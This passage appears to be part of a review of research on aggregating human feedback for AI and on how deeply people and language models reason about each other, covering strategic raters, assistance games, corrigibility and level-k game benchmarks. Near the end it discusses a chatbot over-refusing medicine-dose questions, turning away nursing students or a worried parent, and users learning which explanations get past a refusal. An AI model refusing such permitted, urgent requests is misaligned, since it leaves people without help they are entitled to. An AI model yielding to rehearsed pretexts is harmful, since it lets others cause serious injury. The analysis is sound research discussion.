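A rule that ignores exaggeration also ignores real differences in how much people care. Suppose an answer benefits nine people by 1 each and harms a tenth by 20. It does more harm than good, but it wins a vote by nine to one. The tenth person can't win by lying, but also can't show how much is at stake. In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) study rules of this kind, which consider only which option each person prefers. One is random dictatorship, which settles each question as a randomly chosen person would. They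 prove that it is strategy-proof but can achieve an arbitrarily small share of the best possible total benefit.

In practice the loss may be much smaller. Wojtowicz and colleagues applied random dictatorship to four sets of real preferences, about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and language-model answers (the last from 2,387 people). It lost only a limited fraction of the best total, because none of the data included a small group with very strong preferences opposed by a nearly indifferent majority. A developer can't count on a similarly small loss for safety rules, because the people at serious risk are often few.

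Wojtowicz and colleagues also find that ordinary pooled feedback becomes strategy-proof if raters always choose the answer they prefer. This differs from the other results because it rests on different assumptions. In the usual model, a rater who slightly prefers A picks it perhaps 55% of the time, so the reward model can infer how strong the preference is. That rater can exaggerate by picking A every time. Raters who already pick A every time when answering honestly cannot exaggerate this way. The result also assumes that the finished model gives each answer about as often as raters chose it. If the developer tunes the model to give only the highest-scoring answer, raters can again benefit from misreporting.

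Developers could also reward honesty. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) mentions schemes that pay raters based on how their answers compare with other people's. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (2026) aims to give truthful raters more influence or pay over time than those who misreport. These schemes suit questions with a correct answer better than disagreements about values. Paying raters for agreeing with others, for instance, can penalise an honest rater with an unusual view.

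### Steering with honest feedback

Strategy-proof rules stop raters from gaining by misreporting, but they don't restrict whoever decides which rater sees which answer. *Feedback Gerrymandering* (Liu, Guo and Conitzer, 2026) gives an example with two raters. Alice tends to find health answers unsafe, and Bob tends to find political answers unsafe. Giving Alice the health answer and Bob the political one makes the assistant look more dangerous than the reverse assignment would, although both raters are honest and do the same amount of work.

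Liu and colleagues tested this by reusing recorded judgments of chatbot safety. They used each person's past judgments to predict who would call a new answer unsafe, then assigned raters based on those predictions, keeping everyone's workload and each panel's gender balance the same. In one test, the model trained on the raters' judgments flagged 72% of new answers as unsafe, compared with 16% when assignments ignored past judgments. In a second test, it flagged 5% instead of none, and a third test was inconclusive, so the size of the danger depends on the data. In a separate task about road hazards, fixing some of the assignments by a rule that ignored past judgments reduced the collector's influence.

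### How much strategic rating happens

*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* states flatly that annotators are strategic once they understand how their answers are combined, but the support it cites is a proof that they can gain from misreporting. Kleine Buening and colleagues also offer theory but no data from real raters. None of these papers documents paid raters misreporting to steer a deployed language model. The best behavioural evidence comes from music recommendations and bargaining games, where people knew or believed that their choices would shape the system.

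A lone rater among many also has little to gain. In the caution example, overstating a score by 4 points moved the average of five raters by 0.8, but it would move the average of 1,000 by only 0.004. As the number of raters grows, the incentive to exaggerate shrinks, while the worst-case loss from using a strategy-proof rule rises. A coordinated group is more dangerous. If 100 of the 1,000 raters overstate their scores by 4 points, the average moves by 0.4. Such groups can probably target public feedback buttons more easily than a panel chosen by the developer.

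Ratings can be unreliable even when raters aren't being strategic. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that many raters have no settled opinion and make one up on the spot. In two datasets, removing highly inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by more than 13 points out of 100. This problem looks more common than strategic rating, and it needs a different fix. Filtering for consistency might even favour strategic raters, since someone who always exaggerates in the same direction can look more consistent than an honest person who is torn.

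An experiment like the one with the music player could distinguish inattentive raters from strategic ones. A developer could tell some raters that it will average their scores and others that it will use the median, then ask both groups to score the same answers. Inattentive raters should respond alike under both descriptions. If the scores are more extreme when raters expect an average, at least some of them are probably trying to steer the result.

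## Inferring what a person wants when the person is teaching

Raters who disagree have a reason to mislead a system that learns from them. Listeners in the music-player experiment mostly wanted the software to learn their tastes correctly, and they skipped and rated songs to teach it. A system can learn faster from such people if it recognises that they are teaching, but it learns the wrong thing if it treats an action as teaching when the person didn't mean it that way.

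### A game with one payoff

Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues set out the standard model of this situation in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016). A person and a robot act in the same world and both receive the reward

R(s, a<sub>H</sub>, a<sub>R</sub>; θ)

Here s is the state of the world, a<sub>H</sub> and a<sub>R</sub> are the person's and the robot's actions, and θ is the goal, which only the person knows. The robot starts with a probability for each possible goal and updates these probabilities as it watches the person act. Researchers now call this an assistance game. Both get more reward once the robot knows the goal, so the person has a reason to teach and the robot has a reason to learn without being told to.

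Solving the game exactly is hard because the robot needs a belief about the goal, the person needs a belief about the robot's belief, and so on without end. Two perfectly rational players who agreed on their strategies beforehand could avoid this regress, but people and robots usually have no such agreement. In practice, designers cut the reasoning off after a step or two.

### Grass or pavement

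Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, describe a robot that watches its owner walk somewhere. The robot knows that walking on the pavement is fine but doesn't know whether the owner minds people walking on the grass. The pavement and grass routes are equally good for the owner.

A literal person just pursues the goal. If the grass is fine, they take either route with equal probability, and if it isn't, they keep to the pavement. A pedagogic person chooses the route that will best show a watching robot the rule, so they always walk on the grass if it is fine. A literal robot assumes it is watching a literal person, while a pedagogic robot, which some researchers call "pragmatic", assumes it is watching a pedagogic one.

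If the owner walks on the grass, both robots conclude that the grass is fine. They differ when the owner takes the pavement. Suppose half of all owners don't mind people on the grass. Of 100 literal owners, 50 don't mind, and 25 of those walk on the grass. The other 75 owners take the pavement, including 25 who don't mind the grass. The literal robot therefore puts the chance that the grass is fine at one in three. The pedagogic robot puts it at zero, because an owner who didn't mind would have walked on the grass to show it.

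The literal robot models the person's behaviour as unaffected by its presence, so it is a depth-0 design. The pedagogic robot is a depth-2 design because it models people as choosing their actions with its reaction in mind.

### The case for the pedagogic robot

In *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*, Fisac, Gates and colleagues (2017) argued that robots should expect people to teach, because people are good at judging what others know. They simulated a kitchen in which a person and a robot cook together and the person can't or won't name the dish. In one example, the person wants soup, but the robot initially believes they want salad. Both dishes need chopped tomatoes and toasted bread, but only the salad needs spinach. When the person waits instead of adding spinach, a robot that expects teaching infers that someone who wanted salad would have added it, and switches to soup. A literal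 robot, which doesn't expect teaching, sees the same actions and still gets the dish wrong.

Fisac and colleagues then simulated a kitchen with four possible recipes and varied how reliably the person chose good actions.

| Simulated person | Success, literal pair | Success, pedagogic pair |
|---|---|---|
| Very erratic | 24% | 29% |
| Fairly erratic | 38% | 70% |
| Mostly reliable | 46% | 97% |
| Perfectly rational | 71% | 100% |

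These are large gains, but each column pairs a robot with the kind of person it expects, so the table doesn't show what happens when a pedagogic robot works with someone who isn't teaching. The simulated person also knows what the robot currently believes, which real people have to guess. Li, Shi and colleagues (2026) drop that assumption in *Belief-Driven Value Alignment for Human-Robot Collaboration*, where the person estimates the robot's belief as the task goes on. They found that a better estimate allowed more targeted teaching and brought the robot closer to the person's goal.

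A person and a robot may also settle on different conventions for what a signal means. In an example from Fisac and colleagues, a person can press a red or a blue button to ask for a red or a blue object. Matching the colours is the obvious choice, but the reverse would work just as well if both sides expected it.

### Which mismatch is worse

A designer often doesn't know which kind of person the robot will meet. Milli and Dragan proved that one kind of mismatch is never better than the other. Write H<sub>0</sub> and R<sub>0</sub> for the literal person and robot, H<sub>1</sub> and R<sub>1</sub> for the pedagogic ones, and U for the payoff they share. Then

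U(H<sub>1</sub>, R<sub>1</sub>) ≥ U(H<sub>1</sub>, R<sub>0</sub>) ≥ U(H<sub>0</sub>, R<sub>0</sub>) ≥ U(H<sub>0</sub>, R<sub>1</sub>)

The proof takes one line for each inequality:

- U(H<sub>1</sub>, R<sub>1</sub>) ≥ U(H<sub>1</sub>, R<sub>0</sub>), because R<sub>1</sub> is by definition the best response to H<sub>1</sub>, so no other robot does better with a pedagogic person.
- U(H<sub>1</sub>, R<sub>0</sub>) ≥ U(H<sub>0</sub>, R<sub>0</sub>), because the pedagogic person changes their behaviour in order to do better with the literal robot. Their teaching can be clumsy, as long as it is no worse than not teaching at all.
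- U(H<sub>0</sub>, R<sub>0</sub>) ≥ U(H<sub>0</sub>, R<sub>1</sub>), because R<sub>0</sub> is the best response to H<sub>0</sub>.

A literal robot with a pedagogic person therefore does at least as well as a pedagogic robot with a literal person, whatever the task.

Some invented payoffs for the garden show the size of the differences. After watching its owner, the robot has to make a delivery. Crossing the grass gains 4 if the owner doesn't mind and loses 10 if the owner does, while going round gains nothing. The robot can also ask the owner first, which costs 1. When the owner has taken the pavement, the literal robot expects to gain ⅓ × 3 − ⅔ × 1 = ⅓ by asking, so it asks. The pedagogic robot is sure that the grass is off limits and goes round. Averaged over owners who mind and owners who don't, the payoffs are:

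| | Literal person | Pedagogic person |
|---|---|---|
| **Literal robot** | 1.25 | 1.5 |
| **Pedagogic robot** | 1 | 2 |

The literal robot has the better worst case, 1.25 against 1, but the pedagogic robot has the better average when more than a third of people teach. If a share q of people teach, the pedagogic robot averages 1 + q and the literal robot averages 1.25 + 0.25q. The worst-case ranking holds in every game of this kind, but the break-even share depends on the payoffs, and a designer choosing between the robots has to measure how many people teach.

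The ranking also requires a common payoff. Suppose the robot learns from a neighbour who wants it off the grass, even though the owner doesn't mind. The neighbour takes the pavement to mislead the robot, which raises the neighbour's payoff and lowers the robot's. The middle inequality then fails, so the comparison between the two mismatches no longer holds. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) studies robots that serve several people with different goals, and notes that these people may have a reason to mislead the robot. That reason is weaker if a misleading demonstration requires them to give up something they value.

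### Sixty people on coloured tiles

Milli and Dragan tested their ranking on data from an earlier experiment by Mark Ho and colleagues, in which 60 people moved through grids of coloured tiles towards a goal worth 10 points. Each of three colours was either safe or lost the player 2 points per step, so there were eight possible sets of rules. Participants knew the rules and earned two cents per point. Half of the experiment was an ordinary game. In the other half, participants learned that another person would watch their moves and then play on a different grid, and that they would receive that person's points as a bonus. These teachers tended to visit several safe colours and to loop over safe tiles, which someone who only wanted to reach the goal had no reason to do.

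Both robots then had to guess the rules from each participant's moves. As the ranking predicts, the pedagogic robot did significantly worse with people who were not teaching than the literal robot did with people who were trying to teach. Surprisingly, the literal robot also did slightly better than the pedagogic robot with people who were trying to teach. That difference was not statistically significant, so the safest reading is that the pedagogic robot had no advantage with them.

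One reason is that many of them did not fit the robot's model of a teacher. The pedagogic model fit better than the literal model for only 70.0% of the intended teachers. The literal model fit better for 89.7% of the people who were just playing. When Milli and Dragan simulated a population in which 30% of the teachers behaved literally, the pedagogic robot's accuracy fell by about ten percentage points, to 90%, while the literal robot's hardly changed.

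However, the pedagogic robot still performed better in that simulation, so a mixture of teachers and non-teachers explains only part of the result. Real teachers must also have departed from the model in other ways, which nobody has identified. The participants were also teaching another person, and might have taught a robot differently, for instance by repeating themselves more.

### Better predictions, worse inferences

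Giving the robot a more accurate model of people may not help it infer what they want. Milli and Dragan tested a model in which each person mixes literal and pedagogic moves. It predicted the teachers' moves much better than a purely literal or purely pedagogic model did, but the robot that used it guessed the rules no better.

They give a small example of how this can happen. Nine people, three with goal A and six with goal B, each take one of three routes. The two models make the same predictions for goal A but different ones for goal B.

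| | Route 1 | Route 2 | Route 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with goal A | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| People with goal B | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Both models, goal A | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Model 1, goal B | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Model 2, goal B | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |

Model 1 matches the true frequencies exactly. It gives the nine choices a joint probability of (2/3)<sup>6</sup>(1/3)<sup>3</sup>, or 0.0033, four times model 2's (2/3)<sup>4</sup>(1/3)<sup>5</sup>.

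The robot, however, has to infer the goal from the route. Routes 1 and 3 reveal the goal under both models, so only the three people on route 2 affect the comparison. The robot assumes that the two goals are equally common. Under model 1, route 2 is equally likely for either goal, so the robot gives each person's true goal a probability of 1/2, and the product for all three is (1/2)<sup>3</sup> = 0.125. Under model 2, route 2 is twice as likely for goal B, so the robot gives the true goal a probability of 1/3 for the one person with goal A and 2/3 for each of the two with goal B. The product is (1/3)(2/3)<sup>2</sup> = 0.148, so model 2 is better for inferring goals even though it predicts routes less well.

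The reversal depends on a second error. Goal B is twice as common as goal A, and model 2's mistake about route 2 happens to offset the robot's mistake about the goals. If the robot knew how common each goal was, model 1 would score 0.148 and model 2 only 0.128. Greater accuracy is therefore harmless when everything else in the model is right. But no model of people is right about everything, and correcting one error can make the robot's inferences worse if that error had been offsetting another. Designers should test how well the robot infers goals using a model of people, as well as how well the model predicts behaviour.

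### A robot that nobody can correct

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026) defend the pedagogic robot on different grounds in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*. They argue that even if its model of people is wrong, the robot gives people more control because it responds more to what they do.

In their example, two blocks stand one on top of the other, and the person and then the robot will each add one more. A wide shape needs both new blocks at the side. A tall shape needs one on top and one at the side. Someone who wants the wide shape has to place their block at the side, while a literal person who wants the tall one may start with either position. If b is the robot's initial probability for the wide shape, a literal robot that sees a block go to the side raises it to

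2b / (1 + b)

With b = 0.25 this is only 0.4, so the robot still rates the tall shape as more likely and puts its block on top. If the person puts their block on top instead, the robot completes the tall shape with a block at the side. If b is below 1/3, the robot builds the tall shape whatever the person does. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac call such a robot "incorrigible", because nothing the person can do would correct it.

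A pedagogic robot expects anyone who wants the tall shape to signal it by starting on top. It therefore takes a block at the side as a clear request for the wide shape, so the person can obtain either shape. The paper proves that a single round of this reasoning gives the best possible result in games where every goal has its own signal and signalling does not reduce the payoff.

This is compatible with Milli and Dragan's ranking. Suppose a quarter of people want the wide shape. The literal robot always builds the tall one, so it succeeds 75% of the time. The pedagogic robot succeeds every time with people who teach, but only 62.5% of the time with literal people, because half of those who want the tall shape start at the side and get the wide one. Control is of little use to people who don't know the signal, but it becomes more useful with practice, since someone who got the wrong shape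 can start on top next time. Practice doesn't help someone who wants the wide shape from the literal robot, because it builds the tall one wherever they start.

The derivation has a weak point when b is below 1/3. A literal robot will then complete the tall shape anyway, so a person who wants it has no obvious reason to start on top. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac supply a reason by assuming that the literal robot occasionally makes mistakes, and makes fewer after a clear signal. The more reliable people think the robot is, the smaller the advantage of signaling clearly, and soon only a nearly perfect reasoner would act on it. In the paper's numbering, which follows the level-k model, the pedagogic person is at level 2 and the pedagogic robot at level 3, but many people in the guessing games stopped after one step. The paper has no experiment with people, so it is unclear whether they would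 use the signal.

### When the AI does the showing

The best evidence that a deeper model of people can help comes from *On the Utility of Accounting for Human Beliefs about AI Intention* (Yu, Kasumba and colleagues, 2024), which reports a series of experiments with about 1,000 recruited participants. A 2025 version of the paper illustrates the idea with an example in which a person and an AI respond to a fire. They must fetch a hydrant and an extinguisher, one each, without talking. The hydrant is closer to both of them. An AI that treats the person's behaviour as fixed leaves them the hydrant and makes the longer trip to the extinguisher. If people watch the AI and adapt, it can do better by heading straight for the hydrant, so that the person sees this and fetches the extinguisher.

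In the experiments, a person and an AI moved at the same time on an 8-by-8 grid, and each could reach one star and one triangle. They scored only if both reached the same kind of symbol without colliding. Yu and colleagues recorded how 190 people played and trained a model to imitate them. It predicted 79% of people's moves in new data, while a model based on the assumption that people always took the shortest path predicted only 45%. The researchers then built two AIs. "Behaviour-AI" predicted that its partner would act like the imitation model. "Belief-AI" also predicted that its partner would work out Belief-AI's goal from its moves and respond.

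In the main test, 400 people each played 30 games with one of five AIs, assigned at random. Teams with Belief-AI scored highest, significantly above teams with Behaviour-AI (p < 0.0001). The paper gives exact scores for simulated partners but shows the human teams' average scores only in a chart.

| Simulated partner | With Behaviour-AI | With Belief-AI |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores the AI's goal, 8-by-8 grid | 0.633 | 0.576 |
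| Infers the AI's goal, 8-by-8 grid | 0.657 | 0.768 |
| Ignores the AI's goal, 6-by-6 grids | 0.758 | 0.455 |
| Infers the AI's goal, 6-by-6 grids | 0.727 | 0.781 |

On the larger grid, the four scores follow Milli and Dragan's ranking. In the smaller version, where the players moved on separate grids, the middle inequality fails because, with Behaviour-AI, the partner who infers the AI's goal does worse than the one who ignores it (0.727 against 0.758). The proof assumes that the more sophisticated person does no worse than the less sophisticated one, which wasn't true of this simulated partner. The deep AI with a partner who ignores its goal still has the worst score.

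Belief-AI is the better choice on the larger grid if more than about 34% of partners infer its goal. On the smaller grids the threshold is about 85%, because Belief-AI does so badly with partners who don't. But in a separate test with 300 participants, people scored higher with Belief-AI on the smaller grids too. Either most of them were watching the AI's moves, or those who weren't coped better than the simulated partner did.

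There is direct evidence that people were watching the AI's moves. The imitation model, given a random goal for the person, predicted 61% of the moves in the main test, and 73% when it also allowed for what people would infer about the AI's goal. In one layout, which Yu and colleagues picked to illustrate the difference between two AIs, Belief-AI began by moving up, towards the star, and 10 of its 12 human partners went to the star as well. An AI that had only practised with itself moved down, which revealed nothing about its goal, and 5 of its 13 partners ended up at the same symbol. In another layout, the two AIs did about equally well.

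These findings don't contradict Milli and Dragan's. In their ranking, a deep robot paired with the kind of person it expects ranks highest, and people in this task largely behaved as the AI expected. Yu and colleagues' participants also had an easier job, because they only had to notice where the AI was going, whereas a person teaching a robot has to imagine how it will interpret each move. Even so, in a separate test, people who watched four to eight moves by an ordinary AI correctly chose which of two goals it had only 55 to 60% of the time. Training the AI to make its goal obvious raised this to just over 70%. An AI that makes its own intentions clear seems a safer use of a deep model than one that looks for hidden lessons in what people do. If the person misses the signal, the AI may waste some effort, but it hasn't drawn a false conclusion about what they want.

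Language models may also be able to act as the teacher. In *Do Large Language Models Mentalize When They Teach?*, Harootonian, Ho and colleagues (2026) showed models a learner's path through a network of rewards and let them reveal one link the learner could use. Most models' choices most closely matched those of an ideal teacher who works out which links the learner doesn't know about.

### Assistants that can ask

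Most early assistance games had about ten possible goals or fewer, far too few for a general assistant. *AssistanceZero* (2025) handles around 10<sup>400</sup> goals. To keep the problem manageable, it assumes that a person's behaviour depends only on their goal and the current state of the world, which rules out a teacher who changes a lesson because the assistant misunderstood the last one.

An assistant that uses language can avoid much of the guesswork by asking. In the 2025 study *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration*, simulated robots that relied on existing methods made about 13 mistakes per task. A new system that asked about two questions per task made three or four mistakes. Some of the improvement came from other changes in the system.

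*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) gives an assistant a rule for when to ask the user a question. The assistant lists what the user might mean, simulates their answers, and asks only if the expected improvement in the result is worth the user's trouble. The literal robot in the garden faced a similar choice, where asking was worth ⅓ and going round was worth nothing. On household tasks, the assistant satisfied 56 to 59% of users' preferences. A model trained to ask clarifying questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions. When users could easily correct a mistake afterwards, the assistant often acted at once, which was the efficient choice. Ordinary reasoning models asked fewer questions the more they reasoned, the opposite of what a cautious designer would want.

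The users in these tests were language models. The assistant's model of the user differed from the model that generated the answers, so it was somewhat misspecified, but probably less than it would be with real people.

*When Contextual Inference Fails* (Bila, Naszádi and colleagues, 2026) tests whether language models can tell which speakers leave things out on purpose. A speaker tells the model to build a stack of coloured blocks and sometimes omits the colour or the number. "Pragmatic Pia" omits a detail only when it matches the previous stack. When "Literal Lisa" omits one, it matches in only 4 of 12 cases. The model earns 10 points for a correct structure, loses 10 for a wrong one, and loses 5 for asking a question. Asking therefore guarantees 5 points, and guessing is better only if the chance of being right is above 75%. The best policy is to guess with Pia and, once the pattern is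 clear, to ask Lisa every time.

| Model | Questions to Pia | Questions to Lisa | Structures correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.25 | 0 | 73.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 11.75 | 12 | 85.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8.5 | 9.5 | 89.4% |

None of the three models came close to following this policy. GPT-5.1 almost never asked, and the other two asked both speakers at nearly the same rate. Yet when Bila and colleagues had the models rate their confidence on a four-point scale, GPT-5.1's rating was 0.6 points lower with Lisa than with Pia, and Gemini's was 0.28 points lower. These two models distinguished between the speakers but did not use the difference when deciding whether to ask. Newer models have since replaced all three and may do better.

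People adjusted more, even though nobody answered their questions. In an earlier version of the task, 40 of the 80 human participants typed at least one question, and those 40 asked questions in 37% of trials with Lisa and 28% of trials with Pia.

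## How deeply language models reason about people

Two of the language models in the block-building test noticed a difference between the speakers but did not act on it. To adapt to someone, a model has to follow a chain of reasoning such as "she expects me to expect this" and judge how long a chain suits that person. Researchers have measured both abilities with games like those they use to test people. Several recent models can follow long chains when told the length, but models are less reliable at choosing the length themselves.

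### Games in which every level shows

A game can measure how deeply a player reasons only if each level of reasoning leads to a different choice. Zhang and Sarkar (2026), in *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs*, point out that many familiar games don't meet this condition. Suppose two players claim shares of ten items and get nothing if their claims add up to more than ten. If a level-0 player claims three, a level-1 player claims the other seven, and a level-2 player claims three again, so an observer can't tell level 0 from level 2.

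Models may also have memorised the answers to famous games. Zhang and Sarkar therefore altered the 11–20 game so that players choose a number from 50 to 70 and earn the largest bonus by undercutting the opponent by exactly two. A level-0 player picks 70, a level-1 player picks 68, and so on down to 50 at level 10. A model could still get these answers by repeatedly subtracting two, without reasoning about the opponent.

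A new game with five players in a ring guards against that shortcut. Each player picks a number from 1 to 20 and earns that amount, plus 10 if the number is exactly 3 below the left-hand neighbour's or 3 if it is exactly 7 above the right-hand neighbour's. Players at levels 0 to 3 pick 20, 17, 14 and 11. A level 4 player picks 18 instead of continuing the pattern to 8, because against neighbours who pick 11, 18 earns 21 and 8 earns only 18.

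The other two games were an auction in which both players pay their bids and a bargaining game over a prize of 20. Four models played against simulated opponents at levels 0 to 9, so the right answer ranged from level 1 to level 10. In one version the prompt described the opponent's level, and in the other the models could look at 30 of the opponent's past moves. The table gives the share of answers at exactly the right level. The "other three" are DeepSeek V4 Pro, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 3.6 27B.

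| Game | Claude Sonnet 4.6, told the level | Other three, told the level | All four, shown past moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered 11–20 | 49% | 88.5–91% | 80.5–90.5% |
| Auction | 54% | 87.5–92.5% | 10–18% |
| Bargaining | 49% | 83.5–88% | 0.5–2.5% |
| Ring | 41% | 71–87% | 55–66% |

Sonnet, which newer models have since superseded, calculated each step correctly but usually stopped one step short. Its scores rise to between 91% and 100% if answers off by one level also count. The problem began at about the point where the prompts switched from describing the opponent in ordinary language to naming its level, so the wording may have contributed.

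### What the low scores mean

Much of the collapse in the auction and the bargaining game probably comes from the scoring rather than from a failure to read the opponent. The scoring assumed an opponent who made no errors, but the opponents' past moves included random ones.

In the auction, the prize is 12 and a level-1 opponent should bid 1. Under Zhang and Sarkar's formula for generating past moves, even the most consistent opponents bid 1 only about 67% of the time and usually bid higher otherwise. The scoring counts 2 as the right reply, which would earn 7.4 on average against those bids, but a bid of 3 would earn 8.1. In the bargaining game, the expected demand against a level-1 opponent is 18, which would earn 5.9 on average, while a demand of 15 would earn 10.5. A model that gave the best reply to the moves it saw would get no credit in either game. The auction scores are consistent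 with models answering this way, because between 77.5% and 89.5% of answers were within one level of the expected one.

The models' written reasoning better shows whether they treated the opponent as strategic. When they saw only past moves, Sonnet mentioned that the opponent might be thinking about its choice in 6% of trials, compared with 28% for Qwen, 39% for Gemma and 66% for DeepSeek. In the remaining trials, the models seem mostly to have treated the opponent's behaviour as a fixed pattern, which is the depth-0 approach. That was reasonable because the moves came from games against other players. All four models were more accurate when they considered the opponent's view (40% versus 19% for Sonnet), although they may have done so more often in the easier games.

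Against opponents who were not at all strategic, the models tended to go several steps too far, even when they had described the opponent correctly in their reasoning. The random errors may explain some of this too.

### Holding one level

Earlier models reasoned less deeply. In *CHBench*, Liu, Du and colleagues (2025) had six models, all since superseded, play 15 small games against one another, for 30 rounds each, and estimated each model's average level of reasoning. In some versions, the models first talked to an "advisor", a second copy of the same model, or saw a record of earlier rounds.

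| Model | Basic version | With an advisor | With a record of earlier rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1.13 | 0.54 | 1.54 |
| GPT-4o | 1.10 | 0.60 | 1.18 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1.05 | 0.57 | 1.09 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.74 | 0.30 | 1.03 |
| Qwen-max | 0.68 | 0.27 | 1.15 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.66 | 0.95 | 1.46 |

Averages near 1 suggest that these models often treated their opponents as non-strategic. However, the prompt required a single number with no explanation, so the models could not reason in writing.

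Each model's reasoning level barely changed from one opponent to another. Liu and colleagues take this as a sign that their measure is reliable, but it could also mean that the models did not adapt. The experiment can't settle the question because models knew nothing about their opponents in the basic version, and when they did have a record of past rounds, their opponents were other models of similar depth.

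*LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) gives clearer evidence that models fail to adjust. It tested cooperation in six sizes of Qwen 2.5, which later Qwen models have superseded. Four players each received 20 tokens a round for ten rounds. Every token put into a shared pot paid 0.4 to each of the four, so contributing helped the group but cost the contributor a net 0.6. People usually start by giving about half their tokens and then give less. In the human data Teo used, contributions fell by 0.91 tokens a round, while the models' contributions rose by 0.13 to 0.24 on average, depending on size. Even when the prompt identified the last round, the largest model nearly always kept contributing as before.

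The largest model could respond to others. When Teo told it the average amount the other players gave, it gave 0.47 to 0.70 tokens more for each extra token in that average, close to the 0.5 to 0.7 typical of people who cooperate only if others do. Teo concludes that a model retrieves a level of reasoning associated with a type of game and sticks to it.

That conclusion rests on one family of models and one repeated game, since the models played Teo's other game, the guessing game, only once. People give less over time partly because free riders disappoint them, but the models played in groups of their own copies, which may contain few free riders. Teo also cites a benchmark by Affonso in which more capable models do stop cooperating in the last round. Not all language models fail to update, since *Game-theory behaviour of large language models* found that agents playing repeated guessing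 games moved towards the equilibrium over time, as people do. Those agents reasoned at only levels 0 to 1, less deeply than people.

### Expecting too much of people

In *Strategizing with AI* (2025), Alekseenko, Dagaev and colleagues had five models each play the guessing game 50 times in each of 16 set-ups, and gave them descriptions of the human opponents from earlier experiments. Because the models generally chose lower numbers than people had, the paper concludes that they see their opponents as more sophisticated than human players do.

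But the winning number in this game is below the average, so choosing a lower number than the average person isn't a mistake. The next table therefore adds a target, two-thirds or half of the human average.

| Opponents and game | Human average | Target | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nagel's students, two-thirds | 36.7 | 24.5 | 22.0 | 22.2 | 16.2 | 14.9 | 2.8 |
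| Nagel's students, one-half | 27.1 | 13.5 | 20.4 | 19.6 | 12.7 | 9.2 | 2.0 |
| First-year economics students, two-thirds | 29.3 | 19.5 | 26.1 | 23.7 | 20.6 | 23.3 | 15.9 |
| Game-theory conference, two-thirds | 19.0 | 12.7 | 20.5 | 21.6 | 15.3 | 7.4 | 0.7 |

In Nagel's two-thirds game, all five models chose numbers that were too low. The two GPT models missed by little more than 2, while Llama's choice of 2.8 would have been right only if the students had averaged about 4. Across the four set-ups, however, 9 of the models' 20 average choices were above the target. Llama consistently overestimated people's reasoning and Gemini usually did, but the GPT models more often underestimated it. The prompt told each model that it had the same skills as its opponents, so some of the choices may reflect role-play. Newer models have since surpassed all five.

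The models adjusted their choices to descriptions of people, though sometimes far too much. In another two-thirds game, Gemini chose 24.9 on average against people who score badly on a short test of reflective thinking and 0.4 against people who score well. Even the audience at a game-theory conference averaged 19, so 0.4 is almost certainly too low.

Newer models don't seem to have solved the problem. In *BehaviorBench* (Huang, Xie and colleagues, 2026), models played the guessing game against recorded human choices, with access to the average of each earlier round. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1 did best, winning 17% of the time. Claude Opus 5 won 16%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 12% and GPT-5.6 Sol 10%. These win rates are hard to judge because an average player in a group of ten would win about 10% of the time. The ranking is more informative, because GPT-4.1 beat several newer models despite being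 much older and doing no extended reasoning. All of these models have also been superseded.

Huang and colleagues also asked the models for a first-round choice and measured how far these choices were from people's. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6 Terra were both 35.5 points away on average. This distance doesn't show whether the models chose higher or lower numbers than people. The most likely explanation is that both models always chose zero and people averaged 35.5, which is close to the average Nagel found.

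The models may be able to predict people better than their choices suggest. When Huang and colleagues asked them to describe how a whole population would choose, their answers were much closer to the human data. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the average distance across all the games fell from 24.9 to 6.5 points. A model that used these predictions to choose its own number would probably win more often.

Deeper reasoning doesn't necessarily help in other games either. In *Not Yet*, Dagaev, Ivanov and colleagues (2026) ran tournaments in which players divided 100 campaign trips among nine states and won a state by visiting it more often than their opponent. More than 200 people took part, and they filled all ten top places even when half the strategies came from models. Deeper reasoning helped only when it matched the level the game required, and players who stopped short of that level or went beyond it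 had no clear advantage over those with simple strategies. People hardly changed their strategies when models joined, unlike the students in Barak and Costa-Gomes's experiment, who chose lower numbers against models.

### Two opposite mistakes

A system that assumes people don't reason strategically underestimates their reasoning, while a model that picks 2.8 against ordinary students overestimates it. Making models reason more deeply could correct the first error but worsen the second. For example, the target in Nagel's two-thirds game was 24.5. The 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model averaged 17.7, which overestimated the students' reasoning, and the 70-billion version averaged 34.1, which underestimated it.

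Suppose a chatbot refuses to tell someone how much of a medicine is dangerous, and the person asks again, saying it is for a nursing course. If the chatbot accepts every such explanation, people will learn which ones work. This is most harmful when many people have a reason to get around the rule and could seriously hurt someone if they succeed. If the chatbot treats every explanation as a ploy, it will turn away real nursing students, and perhaps a parent whose child has just swallowed some tablets. Such refusals do the most harm when nearly everyone asking is honest and needs help urgently.

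A chatbot can overestimate how far people reason without distrusting them. It might give a vague warning and expect the user to work out what it implies. It might also treat silence as a deliberate signal, as the pedagogic robot did when its owner took the pavement. Tired, frightened or very young people are most at risk from these mistakes because they are less likely to reason as far as the chatbot expects.

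### From games to conversation

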